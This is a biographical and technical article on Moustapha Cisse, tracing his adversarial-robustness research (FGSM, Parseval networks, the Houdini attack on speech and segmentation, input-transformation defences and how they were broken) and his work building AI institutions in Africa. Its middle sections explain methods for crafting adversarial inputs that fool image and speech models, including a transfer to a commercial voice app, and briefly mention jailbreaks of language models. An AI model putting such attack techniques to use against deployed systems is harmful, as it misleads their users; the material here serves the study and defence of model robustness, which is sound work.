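# Moustapha Cisse: adversarial robustness research and building AI in Africa

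## Cisse's path to AI research and the problem he took up (to early 2017)

Moustapha Cisse (also written Cissé) is a Senegalese machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur. At Facebook AI Research (FAIR), he studied why neural networks give wrong answers to slightly altered inputs and how to protect them. From 2018 to 2022 he set up and led Google's first AI research centre in Africa, in Accra, according to allAfrica's *Moustapha Cissé dans le classement TIME des 100 personnalités les plus influentes* (2026). He also founded the African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI), a graduate programme at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS), and now runs Kera Health Platforms, a health-technology company in Senegal. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) lists him among its "Leaders".

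### Education and doctoral research

Cisse studied mathematics and physics at Gaston Berger University in Saint-Louis, Senegal. He came to AI there while designing an algorithm for a strategy game, and taught himself the basics from YouTube videos, according to Data Science Nigeria's *10 inspiring Facts about Moustapha Cisse, Google AI Ghana Pioneer Lead* (2018). He then moved to Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris. Koba (2024), in *Moustapha Cisse Harnesses AI for Healthcare*, dates his master's degree in artificial intelligence to 2010. He defended his doctoral thesis, "Efficient Extreme Classification", on 25 July 2014 at LIP6, the university's computer science laboratory. Thierry Artières and Patrick Gallinari supervised it, according to LIP6's *CISSE Mouhamadou Moustapha*.

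Extreme classification is the task of choosing among a very large number of labels, such as the thousands of topics that might apply to a document. The standard method trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for every label, so the computation grows at least in proportion to the number of labels. Cisse instead gave each label a short code of zeros and ones and trained one classifier for each position in the code. In one version he derived the codes from an existing hierarchy of categories. In *Robust Bloom Filters for Large Multilabel Classification Tasks* (2013), Cisse, Usunier and colleagues adapted the Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing whether an element belongs to a set, to items that carry several labels.

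In a Bloom filter, each label switches on a few bits, and a set of labels switches on every bit that any of its members uses. Because labels share bits, an error in one bit can affect several labels. The 2013 paper gives an example with eight labels and six bits. Label 1 uses bits 2, 3 and 5, and label 4 uses bits 1, 3 and 5, so an item with both labels should have bits 1, 2, 3 and 5 switched on. If the classifier for bit 3 wrongly outputs zero, the remaining bits, 1, 2 and 5, are exactly the code of label 3, so the item loses both correct labels and gains a false one.

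The remedy relied on the fact that many labels in real data almost never occur together. Cisse and his co-authors sorted the labels into clusters so that an item's labels nearly always come from one cluster, and gave labels within a cluster codes with no bit in common. Their decoder first picks the cluster that best matches the predicted bits, then picks labels inside it. They proved that, if the clusters are truly exclusive, the expected number of wrong labels is at most twice the number of wrong bits. Real labels do not divide so cleanly, so they took out a few of the most frequent ones and gave each its own classifier.

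Cisse joined FAIR's Paris team in 2016 and stayed for two years and two months, according to SenePlus' *Moustapha Cissé, Monsieur Intelligence artificielle de Google en Afrique*. In a biography from that period for the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning conference, he wrote that he wanted to build an "axiological" AI, one that starts from values. He described the subjects of his research, fairness, transparency and reliability, as its prerequisites. Adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer, are a reliability problem.

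### How a network classifies an image

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, which multiply them by adjustable weights and add up the results. It then produces one score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

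Training needs a measure of how wrong the scores are, and this measure is the loss. A common choice, and the one that Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, give as their example, is the log-loss:

loss = −(score of the correct class) + log(sum of e^score over all classes)

If there are two classes and the correct one scores 3 while the other scores 1, the loss is about 0.13. Swapping the scores raises the loss to about 2.13.

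The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number it depends on increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes this gradient, also yields the gradient with respect to the pixels. An attacker can therefore hold the weights fixed and change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

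### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that tiny changes of this kind are enough, and gave adversarial examples their name. For an image and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the smallest perturbation (the change added to the image) that would make the network output that label. Finding it exactly is too hard with a neural network, so they used an optimisation algorithm to approximate it. This worked on every image they tried, in all the networks they studied. AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, labelled every photograph in one altered set as an ostrich, though the changes were hardly visible.

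Random noise does far less damage than adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. With random noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable to a person, accuracy was still 51%.

The researchers also tested whether the errors were specific to one network. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained a network on each, and tried the perturbations made for one network on the other. At their original size, the perturbations produced an error rate of only 5.9% in the second network, against 2.4% for random noise. When the researchers enlarged them to a size of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that size. So the networks shared weaknesses even though they were trained on different images, but an attacker needed a larger change to exploit them.

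Szegedy and colleagues had no settled explanation for adversarial examples. They suggested that these might occupy small regions of the input space that are too improbable to appear in a test set but lie close to almost every real image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number.

### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. When a linear function has many inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output. Earlier speculation had attributed the vulnerability to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

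Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight and adds the products to get a score, whose sign determines the class. Every weight has size 0.1, some positive and some negative, and an attacker can change each input by at most 0.01. To reduce the score as much as possible, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change reduces the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but together the 10,000 changes reduce it by 10. An image with a score of 5 ends up at −5, in the wrong class.

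If the attacker chose the signs at random, the changes would mostly cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.1. With only 100 inputs, even the worst choice of signs would move it by 0.1. In general, the worst choice moves the score by ε·m·n, where ε is the change to each input, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs, so every additional pixel helps the attacker. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the change per input that exactly reverses a linear score: twice the size of the score, divided by the sum of the sizes of the weights. Here that is 2 × 5 / 1,000, or 0.01 again.

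The size of such a perturbation depends on the norm, the rule used to measure it. Its size is 0.01 under the max norm, which is the largest change to any single input, but 1 under the Euclidean norm, which is the length of the whole change, because 10,000 small changes add up. A claim that a network withstands perturbations "of size 0.01" therefore means little unless the norm is specified. Szegedy and colleagues had minimised the Euclidean norm, while Goodfellow and colleagues limited the max norm.

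For a deep network Goodfellow and colleagues treated the loss as if it were linear in the neighbourhood of the image. The worst perturbation then follows in one step, which they named the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the adversarial example and ε is the limit on the change to each pixel. The sign function reduces each entry in the gradient to its direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This method replaces the slow search used in 2013 with a single gradient calculation.

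With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method caused a shallow classifier to misclassify 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, which is deeper, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1 and nearly all are either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits easily after a change of 0.25. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, ε = 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%.

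*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (August 2016) described the linear account as "currently generally accepted". A later direct check counts against it as the explanation for deep networks. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. If the linear account were right, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lay in different regions, and that the path in the FGSM direction was markedly less linear than a path in a random direction. This result does not affect the arithmetic for linear classifiers or the practical success of FGSM.

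FGSM needed little computation, which made a defence called adversarial training practical. In adversarial training, the network learns from both clean and adversarial examples, and the adversarial ones are recomputed as its weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the two kinds equal weight, and the maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size was almost useless, leaving the error rate between 86% and 91%, which fits the cancellation in the worked example. The 17.9% measures resistance only to a one-step attack. An attacker can instead take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one, a method called iterative FGSM. Even so, adversarial training had become the mainstream defence by the time Cisse took up the problem.

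### What the attacker knows

FGSM needs the gradient, which depends on the weights, so whether an attack is possible in practice depends on what the attacker can find out. Researchers distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge.

- In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and any defence.
- In a gray-box attack the attacker knows the model but not the defence.
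- In a black-box attack the attacker does not know the model's parameters, though Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, allow for some knowledge of its design or training.

Keeping a network's weights secret gives limited protection, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. An attacker can train a substitute network, compute adversarial examples for it and send them to the real target. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the adversarial examples made on their adversarially trained network, which misclassified 19.6% of those made on the ordinary one. Cisse and colleagues concluded that transfer exposes systems already in use to black-box attack and casts doubt on how well networks handle data that differ slightly from their training data.

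### The Lipschitz constant

A defender would like a guarantee that small changes to the input cannot have large effects. The Lipschitz constant of a function expresses this. It is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input, or in symbols the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs, where the double bars stand for the chosen norm. In the worked example, with the input measured by Euclidean length, L is 10: the perturbation has length 1 and moves the score by 10. With the input measured by the max norm, L is 1,000. Cisse's Bloom filter theorem, with its limit of two wrong labels per wrong bit, was a bound of much the same form.

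Szegedy and colleagues had already shown in 2013 that multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. The constant of a layer that only multiplies by a matrix of weights is the matrix's largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can stretch any input. The usual step of setting negative values to zero does not increase it. For the eight weighted layers of AlexNet, they calculated upper bounds between 2.75 and 11, whose product is about 790,000. The network's true sensitivity may be far lower, so a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small enough one rules them out.

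Cisse and colleagues connected the constant to the loss. Write Λ for the Lipschitz constant of the network and λ for that of the loss. If an attacker can change each input by at most ε, then

average loss under attack ≤ average ordinary loss + λ · Λ · ε

For the log-loss and the Euclidean norm, λ is at most √2. If a network has Λ = 1, perturbations of length 1 can therefore raise its average loss by at most about 1.41, whatever method the attacker uses. When Λ is 790,000, the inequality still holds but is too loose to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested penalising large constants during training but, as Cisse and colleagues pointed out, had offered no algorithm or experiments. Cisse's group at FAIR set out to develop an algorithm and test it.

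## Making neural networks harder to fool, and fooling them (2017–2018)

In 2017 Cisse and his co-authors published two defences against adversarial examples, an attack on systems more complex than image classifiers, and a general training method that also affected robustness.

### Parseval networks

The first defence starts from the fact that the average loss under attack is at most the ordinary loss plus λΛε. The attacker chooses ε and the loss function determines λ, so the defender can lower this bound by reducing Λ, the network's Lipschitz constant.

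Λ can grow exponentially with depth because the constants of successive layers multiply, as they did in the bound of about 790,000 for AlexNet. In residual networks, Λ can also grow because each block adds its input to its output, and the constants of the two terms add up. If both constants are 1, the block's constant can be 2, and ten such blocks together can reach 1,024.

Parseval networks keep the constant of every hidden layer close to 1 with two constraints. First, the rows of each weight matrix must be nearly orthonormal, that is, close to length 1 and nearly perpendicular to each other. The matrix's singular values are then all close to 1, so it hardly stretches its input. Second, a Parseval network takes a weighted average of two branches, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, instead of adding them as a residual network does. If both branches have a constant of 1, their average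 cannot have a larger one. The last layer has only ordinary weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

Enforcing orthonormality exactly after every training step would take too much computation. Cisse and colleagues instead followed each step with one cheap correction:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This changes each singular value s to (1 + β)s − βs³, which pulls it towards 1. With β = 0.5, a singular value of 1.2 becomes 0.936 after one step and 0.994 after two, while 0.5 becomes 0.688 and then 0.869. The experiments on CIFAR images used a much smaller β of 0.0003. This moves 1.2 by less than 0.0002 per step, but training took about 78,000 steps. In a fully connected network trained this way, the singular values clustered tightly around 1.

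The researchers tested wide residual networks with FGSM and gave the size of the perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio. At a ratio of 40, the perturbation has 1% of the Euclidean length of the image, and at 33 it has about 2.2%. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes:

| Training | Network | No attack | Ratio 40 | Ratio 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
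| Ordinary | Standard | 79.70% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
| Ordinary | Parseval | 80.72% | 55.41% | 41.19% |
| Adversarial | Standard | 79.23% | 56.71% | 51.78% |
| Adversarial | Parseval | 80.19% | 58.86% | 39.56% |

Without adversarial training, the Parseval network was nearly 11 points more accurate than the standard network at a ratio of 40, and no less accurate on clean images. With adversarial training and the larger perturbation, it was 12 points less accurate. A version that kept the orthonormal weights but added its branches instead of averaging them reached 52.60% in that test, so the averaging probably caused the drop. The paper describes Parseval networks combined with adversarial training as effective against large perturbations, which is true of its CIFAR-10 results but not of these.

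The test also did not match the method's aim. Orthonormal weights limit sensitivity to perturbations measured by Euclidean length, but the researchers attacked only with FGSM in the max norm. FGSM computes a perturbation in one step, and the result is generally not the most damaging one of its Euclidean length. A Euclidean bound also gives little protection in the max norm, because changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by ε produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 55ε. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) describes a later comparison in which a training method called "deep defense" outperformed Parseval regularisation on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

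### Houdini: attacking speech recognition and other complex systems

A speech recogniser outputs a whole sentence, and its users judge it by the word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the length of the correct transcript. This measure, the task loss, has no useful gradient because a slight change to the sound usually leaves the transcript unchanged, and when a word does change, the error rate jumps. Developers therefore train the system on a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss, commonly connectionist temporal classification (CTC) for speech. An attacker can also use the surrogate's gradient, but raising the surrogate loss does not necessarily raise the word error rate by much.

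Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, proposed a surrogate that contains the task loss itself:

Houdini loss = P(γ > score of correct answer − score of predicted answer) × task loss

Here γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. Suppose the correct transcript scores 4, and the predicted one scores 5 and has a word error rate of 0.5. The correct score minus the predicted score is −1, the probability that γ exceeds −1 is 0.84, and the Houdini loss is 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.42. If the predicted transcript's lead grows to 3, the loss rises to 0.499. The Houdini loss never exceeds the task loss, which is the word error rate here, and approaches it as the lead grows.

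The gradient is usable because the task loss is fixed for a given predicted answer and the probability changes smoothly with the scores, with a slope of e^(−gap²/2)/√(2π). Multiplying this slope by the task loss gives the gradient with respect to the scores, and backpropagation carries it to the input. The slope is steepest when the two scores are close and falls to about 1% of its maximum at a gap of 3. When the system's answer is correct, the task loss is zero, so the attacker must supply a different answer to push towards. In the speech experiments, this was "Forty Two" for every recording.

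The researchers attacked a recogniser modelled on DeepSpeech-2, using 2,620 test recordings from Librispeech, a collection of read English speech. The recogniser's word error rate on unaltered recordings was 12%. At ε = 0.05, the smallest perturbation they tried, the CTC-based attack raised the rate to 20%. The Houdini attack raised it to about 46%, 2.3 times the rate under the CTC-based attack.

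To test whether people could hear the changes, the researchers played listeners an original clip and an altered one, then repeated one of the two and asked which it was. Listeners were right 53.73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The paper calls this difference not statistically significant. But at least nine people judged each of 100 clips, and if those answers, at least 900 in total, were independent, guessing would usually give between 47% and 53%. Some changes may therefore have been faintly audible.

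Semantic segmentation labels every pixel in an image, and its task loss is based on how much the predicted regions overlap the true ones. On street scenes, Houdini halved the segmentation score with a perturbation about 30% smaller than an attack using the training loss needed. It could also make the network produce a particular wrong output, such as a region shaped like a cartoon minion, but the final perturbation in these targeted attacks was no smaller than with the training loss. In human pose estimation, Houdini reduced the share of correctly located joints to zero within 100 steps, which an attack using the training loss had not done after 300.

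The researchers played adversarial clips made for their own recogniser to the Google Voice application on an Android phone, and published the transcripts of two. In one, the application transcribed "her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted". This shows that adversarial speech can transfer to an unknown system through the air, but two examples are too few to establish a success rate.

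Targeted attacks on speech were also weak. The system's transcription moved towards the chosen sentence only if that sentence sounded like the original, and even then it contained garbled words. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published targeted attacks on speech-to-text in 2018. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) cites these as evidence that perturbations too small to hear can change a model's output.

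### mixup

*mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) changes the training data instead of the network. It blends two randomly chosen examples and mixes their labels in the same proportion. If a cat photograph has a weight of 0.7 and a dog photograph 0.3, a pixel with a value of 0.8 in the cat photograph and 0.2 in the dog photograph becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The label becomes 70% cat and 30% dog. The weights are drawn at random for each blend, which discourages the network from memorising individual images and encourages its output to change steadily from one example to the next.

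On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 network trained for 200 passes through the data had an error of 22.1% with mixup and 23.6% without it. After 90 passes, the difference was only 0.2 percentage points. Mixup helped more when training labels were wrong. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random, the final test error was 73.9% with ordinary training and 30.9% with mixup.

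Zhang and colleagues also found that networks trained with mixup were more robust to adversarial examples. FGSM follows loss gradients, which depend on how sharply the output varies with the input. Mixup networks had smaller gradients than ordinary ones between training examples, but mixup, unlike a Lipschitz constraint, does not limit the gradient elsewhere.

Researchers were still developing mixup in 2025 and 2026. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) treats it in probabilistic terms, while *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) shows that it can change which model is best. In the 2026 paper's example, the correct label is positive a quarter of the time for one input and three quarters of the time for another. Ordinary training can match both frequencies exactly, but under mixup the best model is a flatter curve that matches neither.

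### Removing the perturbation before classification

A defender can also try to clean the image before it reaches the network, leaving the network's design unchanged. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), which Cisse co-wrote, compared five ways to do this. Three were simple: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of brightness levels, and JPEG compression. The other two were more elaborate and included random choices.

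Total variance minimization discards a random half of the pixels and reconstructs the simplest image that matches the rest, meaning the one with the least total variation (the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels). A row with values 0.50, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.50 has a variation of 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.08, while a flat row has none. The method therefore smooths out small ripples, including most adversarial ones, but keeps strong edges because the image wouldn't match the remaining pixels without them.

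Image quilting rebuilds an image from pieces of other photographs. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5 × 5 pixels from clean ImageNet images. For each part of the incoming image, the program picks at random one of the ten most similar patches, then joins the chosen patches along seams that hide their edges. The result contains no pixel that the attacker has altered.

Networks trained on images transformed in the same way performed much better than those trained on ordinary images. The best defences stopped 60% of gray-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks. The attacks used four methods, and their perturbations averaged 8% of the image's size. Quilting reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images from about 76% to 70%.

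Both figures assume that the attacker does not know about the transformation. In the gray-box tests, the attacker had the retrained network but computed perturbations as if images entered it untransformed. In the black-box tests, the attacker used an ordinary network instead. The same assumption affected a comparison with ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples made on several networks. Against an attack called DeepFool, a combination of transformations kept 51.51% accuracy, compared with 1.84% for the adversarially trained network, but only the transformations benefited from being hidden from the attacker, as Guo and colleagues acknowledged.

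They nevertheless expected the defence to withstand a better-informed attacker, for two reasons. Quilting and total variance minimization are hard to differentiate, so the attacker cannot compute a gradient through them. Both are also random, so a perturbation has to work for every version of the image they might produce.

### How the defence failed

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that neither property was enough. Their attacker knew everything about the network and the transformation except the random choices made for a particular image.

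Athalye and colleagues got around the missing gradient with a technique they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. It relies on the fact that a transformation must leave the image recognisable, so its output is close to its input. For example, when a transformation reduces brightness to eight levels, a very small change to a pixel usually leaves its level unchanged, so the exact gradient is zero and useless. Over a wider range, though, the output rises about as fast as the input, like a staircase built along a ramp. The attacker can therefore apply the real transformation when computing the network's answer, and treat its slope as 1 when working backwards to the gradient. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps.

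They overcame the randomness by averaging the gradient over many random versions of the image. This works because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average loss. The random versions must also have a lot in common for the network to classify them consistently, and an attacker can exploit what they share. A perturbation that raises the average loss enough will fool the network whichever version the defence produces.

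The attack combined its two techniques against total variance minimization and quilting. It reduced accuracy to 0% for the strongest defence at the smallest perturbation Guo and colleagues had considered, about 1% of the image's size. The original tests had found over 60% accuracy at that level. The attack was targeted, and the model put every image in the wrong class the attackers had chosen for it.

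The 60% and 90% figures concern less informed attackers, so the result does not strictly contradict them. After corresponding with Guo and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues noted that the defence might be stronger if the attacker lacks the exact details of the quilting. How much this matters depends on whether a defender can keep those details secret. Guo and colleagues had themselves criticised earlier defences under Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and their own defence failed by that standard.

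Seven of nine defences accepted at the same 2018 conference owed their apparent strength to gradients that were missing, random or numerically unstable. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of them completely and the seventh partly. The adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, which uses a multi-step attack during training, withstood the examination, keeping 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when every pixel value could change by up to 0.031.

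### Adversarial robustness since 2018

Adversarial training has improved since then, but it takes a great deal of computation. Brau and colleagues report that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is 74%, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. The study that produced this figure estimated that reaching about 90%, where accuracy plateaus, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for the 74%. These accuracy figures still depend on which attacks researchers have tried.

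A certified defence instead proves, for a particular image, that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. Lipschitz networks do this with a single calculation. If the network's constant is L, the answer cannot change under any perturbation whose Euclidean length is less than

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

With L = 1 and scores of 3 and 1, this length is about 1.41. The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can have one too.

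Parseval networks were an early step towards such guarantees but could not provide them on their own, because their correction brings the weights only near orthonormality. Brau and colleagues describe two ways later researchers made the constraint exact. One computes the weights with a formula that always yields a permitted matrix. The other updates the weights only within the set of orthogonal matrices, which Cisse and colleagues had considered in 2017 but rejected because it required too much computation. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reduced the computation enough to make this practical by using a short approximation that is accurate when training steps are small.

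Their largest CIFAR-10 network classified 92.7% of clean images correctly. It was both correct and certified against perturbations of Euclidean length 0.14 on 81.7% of images, and against perturbations of length 0.42 on 55.8%. On ImageNet, a network with two billion parameters reached 41.2% certified accuracy at length 0.14, and a version trained for larger perturbations reached 22.4% at length 1. These percentages cannot be compared with the 74% for adversarial training, which comes from a test that measured perturbations in the max norm.

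The main alternative to Lipschitz networks is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the network's answers. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names these as the two leading approaches for Euclidean perturbations. Smoothing works with any existing network, but its guarantee holds only with high probability, and each answer requires running the network many times.

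Software errors can undermine even a mathematical guarantee. Brau and colleagues describe a flaw that let one certification program certify 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust within a distance where adversarial examples existed. Attacks on image classifiers now include stickers, printed images and projected light, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that no single defence covers every kind of attack.

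Lipschitz guarantees have also had little success with transformers, the design behind large language models. Transformers' attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so without modification they have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as strong as those of convolutional networks. For language models, researchers have turned to other attacks. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), begins with image perturbations and ends with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model produce objectionable content. One of its defences, SmoothLLM, again relies on randomness.

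## The case for AI research in Africa and the institutions built on it (2017–2022)

In his robustness papers, Cisse counted a network's answer as wrong whenever it differed from the test set's label. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), Stock and Cisse asked people whether such answers were really wrong, then used adversarial examples to look for biases that accuracy figures hide. A year later, Cisse argued publicly that AI products inherit such biases partly because their makers come from so few places.

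### Which ImageNet errors are really errors

ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, though many photographs show several things. Its makers searched the web for pictures of a given object, such as an airliner, and paid workers to check that the object was there. They did not record what else was in the picture, so a network's prediction of "wing" for a photograph labelled "airliner" counts as wrong.

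Stock and Cisse took every validation image that a network had misclassified and showed it to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker said whether the class the network had predicted was relevant to the image. Stock and Cisse counted the prediction as correct if at least four of the five said yes. They also answered more than 500 of the questions themselves and found almost no false positives at that threshold.

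| Network | Official error | Error after re-judging |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 31.39% | 17.93% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.53% | 14.37% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.85% | 10.87% |
| ResNet-101 | 22.69% | 9.47% |

By this standard, 58% of ResNet-101's supposed errors were acceptable answers. The correction also widened ResNet-101's lead over DenseNet-161 from 0.16 to 1.4 percentage points. When the network was allowed five guesses, the correction cut ResNet-101's error from 6.44% to 1.94%. Stock and Cisse concluded that ImageNet was almost solved by that measure, which would explain why progress on it had slowed.

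Their procedure could only reduce the error, because they did not re-judge answers that matched the official label, even though some of those labels may be wrong. Workers may also be more likely to accept a suggested class than to name it unprompted. Other researchers have since relabelled ImageNet in several ways. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites 2020 and 2021 studies of its labels, and *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), which cites Stock and Cisse, analyses the mistakes that remained.

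Stock and Cisse ran the same test on adversarial examples. On 20 classes, up to ten small steps of iterative FGSM cut ResNet-101's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%, but workers accepted 22% of the new predictions. In one picture, the attack changed "jeep" to "ambulance" by shifting the network's attention to a red cross that was in the image. Some of the failures counted by robustness tests are therefore switches between two defensible labels.

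When workers saw only the eight patches that most supported the network's answer, they accepted 31%. Stock and Cisse presented this as a benefit of explanations, which can reveal an object the viewer had missed. But in other images the patches only made a wrong label look plausible, which would be a drawback for anyone relying on explanations to catch errors.

### A racial bias in the basketball class

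To find biases, Stock and Cisse used the attack to sort each class's images. Images that the network still classified correctly after ten steps were called "prototypes", which best fit what it had learned about the class. Those that changed class after one step were called "criticisms", which fit it poorly.

They tested whether such a selection helps people understand a class. Workers saw six images from each of six classes and then had to assign a new image to one of the classes. They chose correctly 57% of the time when the attack had selected the images, 53% with the best version of an earlier method, MMD-critic, and 50% with random images. Each figure is based on roughly 230 answers and has a standard error of about 3 points, so the attack's advantage may be due to chance.

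For the class "basketball", the selection gave these results:

| Images | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | 20% | 90% |

The training images were nearly balanced, but the network treated pictures of Black people as typical of basketball. Stock and Cisse then found pairs of photographs on the internet that differed mainly in the skin colour of the people shown. In each pair, the network labelled the picture with a Black person "basketball" and gave the other a different label.

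Stock and Cisse suggested that Black people might appear more often in the basketball class than in ImageNet's other classes. Suppose 700 basketball pictures show a Black person and 700 a white person, while the other classes contain 7,000 pictures of Black people and 70,000 of white people. A picture of a Black person then has a 9% chance of being a basketball picture, against 1% for a picture of a white person. A network can learn this association even though the basketball class is balanced. Stock and Cisse did not test this explanation. They inspected only a small selection of prototypes and criticisms and showed few pairs, so their percentages are weak evidence of how large the bias is.

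They also found that the network often gave the label "ping-pong ball" to pictures of Asian people dressed in red. They had concentrated on racial biases because people can easily spot them, and expected there to be many others. Cisse blamed the data, and Data Science Nigeria quotes him as saying "right now we feed our models junk food". But finding a bias also depends on somebody thinking to look for it.

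### "Look to Africa to advance artificial intelligence"

Cisse made the wider argument in *Look to Africa to advance artificial intelligence*, an essay published in *Nature* in 2018, when he was about to open Google's laboratory in Accra. He compared AI to the steam engine and electricity and thought it could improve lives without widening global inequality if more of the world took part in developing it. Most AI experts worked in North America, Europe and Asia, and Africa was barely represented.

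He saw three problems with this. A narrow group of developers can build discrimination into products without intending to. Africans have fewer chances to apply AI to their own needs. And the field loses talented people who never receive the right education.

African researchers also had trouble attending the field's conferences. At a 2016 conference in Barcelona with more than 5,000 participants, Cisse was one of fewer than ten Black people. He responded by co-founding Black in AI, a network for sharing ideas and increasing the representation of Black researchers, which had more than 1,000 members by the time of the essay. Visas were another obstacle. Australia refused him a visa although he was settled and working in Europe, and according to Data Science Nigeria, this kept him from presenting two papers at the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning. *Parseval Networks* appeared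 at that conference.

Cisse thought Africa already had much of what it needed: a young population, growing investment and enthusiastic students. He asked for a pan-African strategy with goals for education, research and industry, and a common fund to pay for coordinated work. He wanted a network of AI institutes that would keep talented people on the continent and work with existing universities and companies. He called on governments to consult local experts and write a shared legal framework. He asked less of companies, and cited Google's AI principles, published that June, as a good example.

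Other sources broadly support several of his figures. He wrote that the 2017 Deep Learning Indaba had hosted 300 students from 23 African countries, and Microsoft's *Deep Learning Indaba 2018* gives almost 300 participants from 22. He put the median age at 19 in Africa and 43 in the European Union. United Nations estimates from 2024 still put Africa's at about 19, while the EU's has risen to almost 45. The $560 million he reported for African technology start-ups in 2017 is weaker support for his case, because venture capital pays for businesses and rarely for laboratories or doctoral students.

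Young, enthusiastic people also need data and electricity to build AI. In *Coming to life*, Gadzala Tirziu (2018) doubted that AI would spread widely in Africa because many countries lacked the statistical capacity, infrastructure and governance it required, though she saw it succeeding in a few.

Some of what Cisse asked for has since arrived. The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. By 2023 the Indaba had met in every part of the continent, according to Deep Learning Indaba's *Yebetumi* (2024). Access has improved more slowly in some regions. An international series of machine-learning summer schools first came to West Africa in 2025, with MLSS Senegal, held at AIMS.

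The essay does not distinguish the claim that AI needs more African researchers from the claim that it needs more research done in Africa. The basketball study supports at most the first, since Cisse did it while working for Facebook in Europe. The second depends on whether researchers in Africa choose problems and collect data that others neglect, and the Accra laboratory later provided some evidence on that.

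### The African Master's in Machine Intelligence

Cisse launched AMMI in September 2018 at the AIMS centre in Kigali, Rwanda. The first class had 31 students from 11 countries, 40% of them women, according to Pan African Visions. In *African Masters in Machine Intelligence* (2018), Facebook promised lecturers from its laboratories in the United States, Canada and France, and $4 million over several years. Google was the other founding sponsor.

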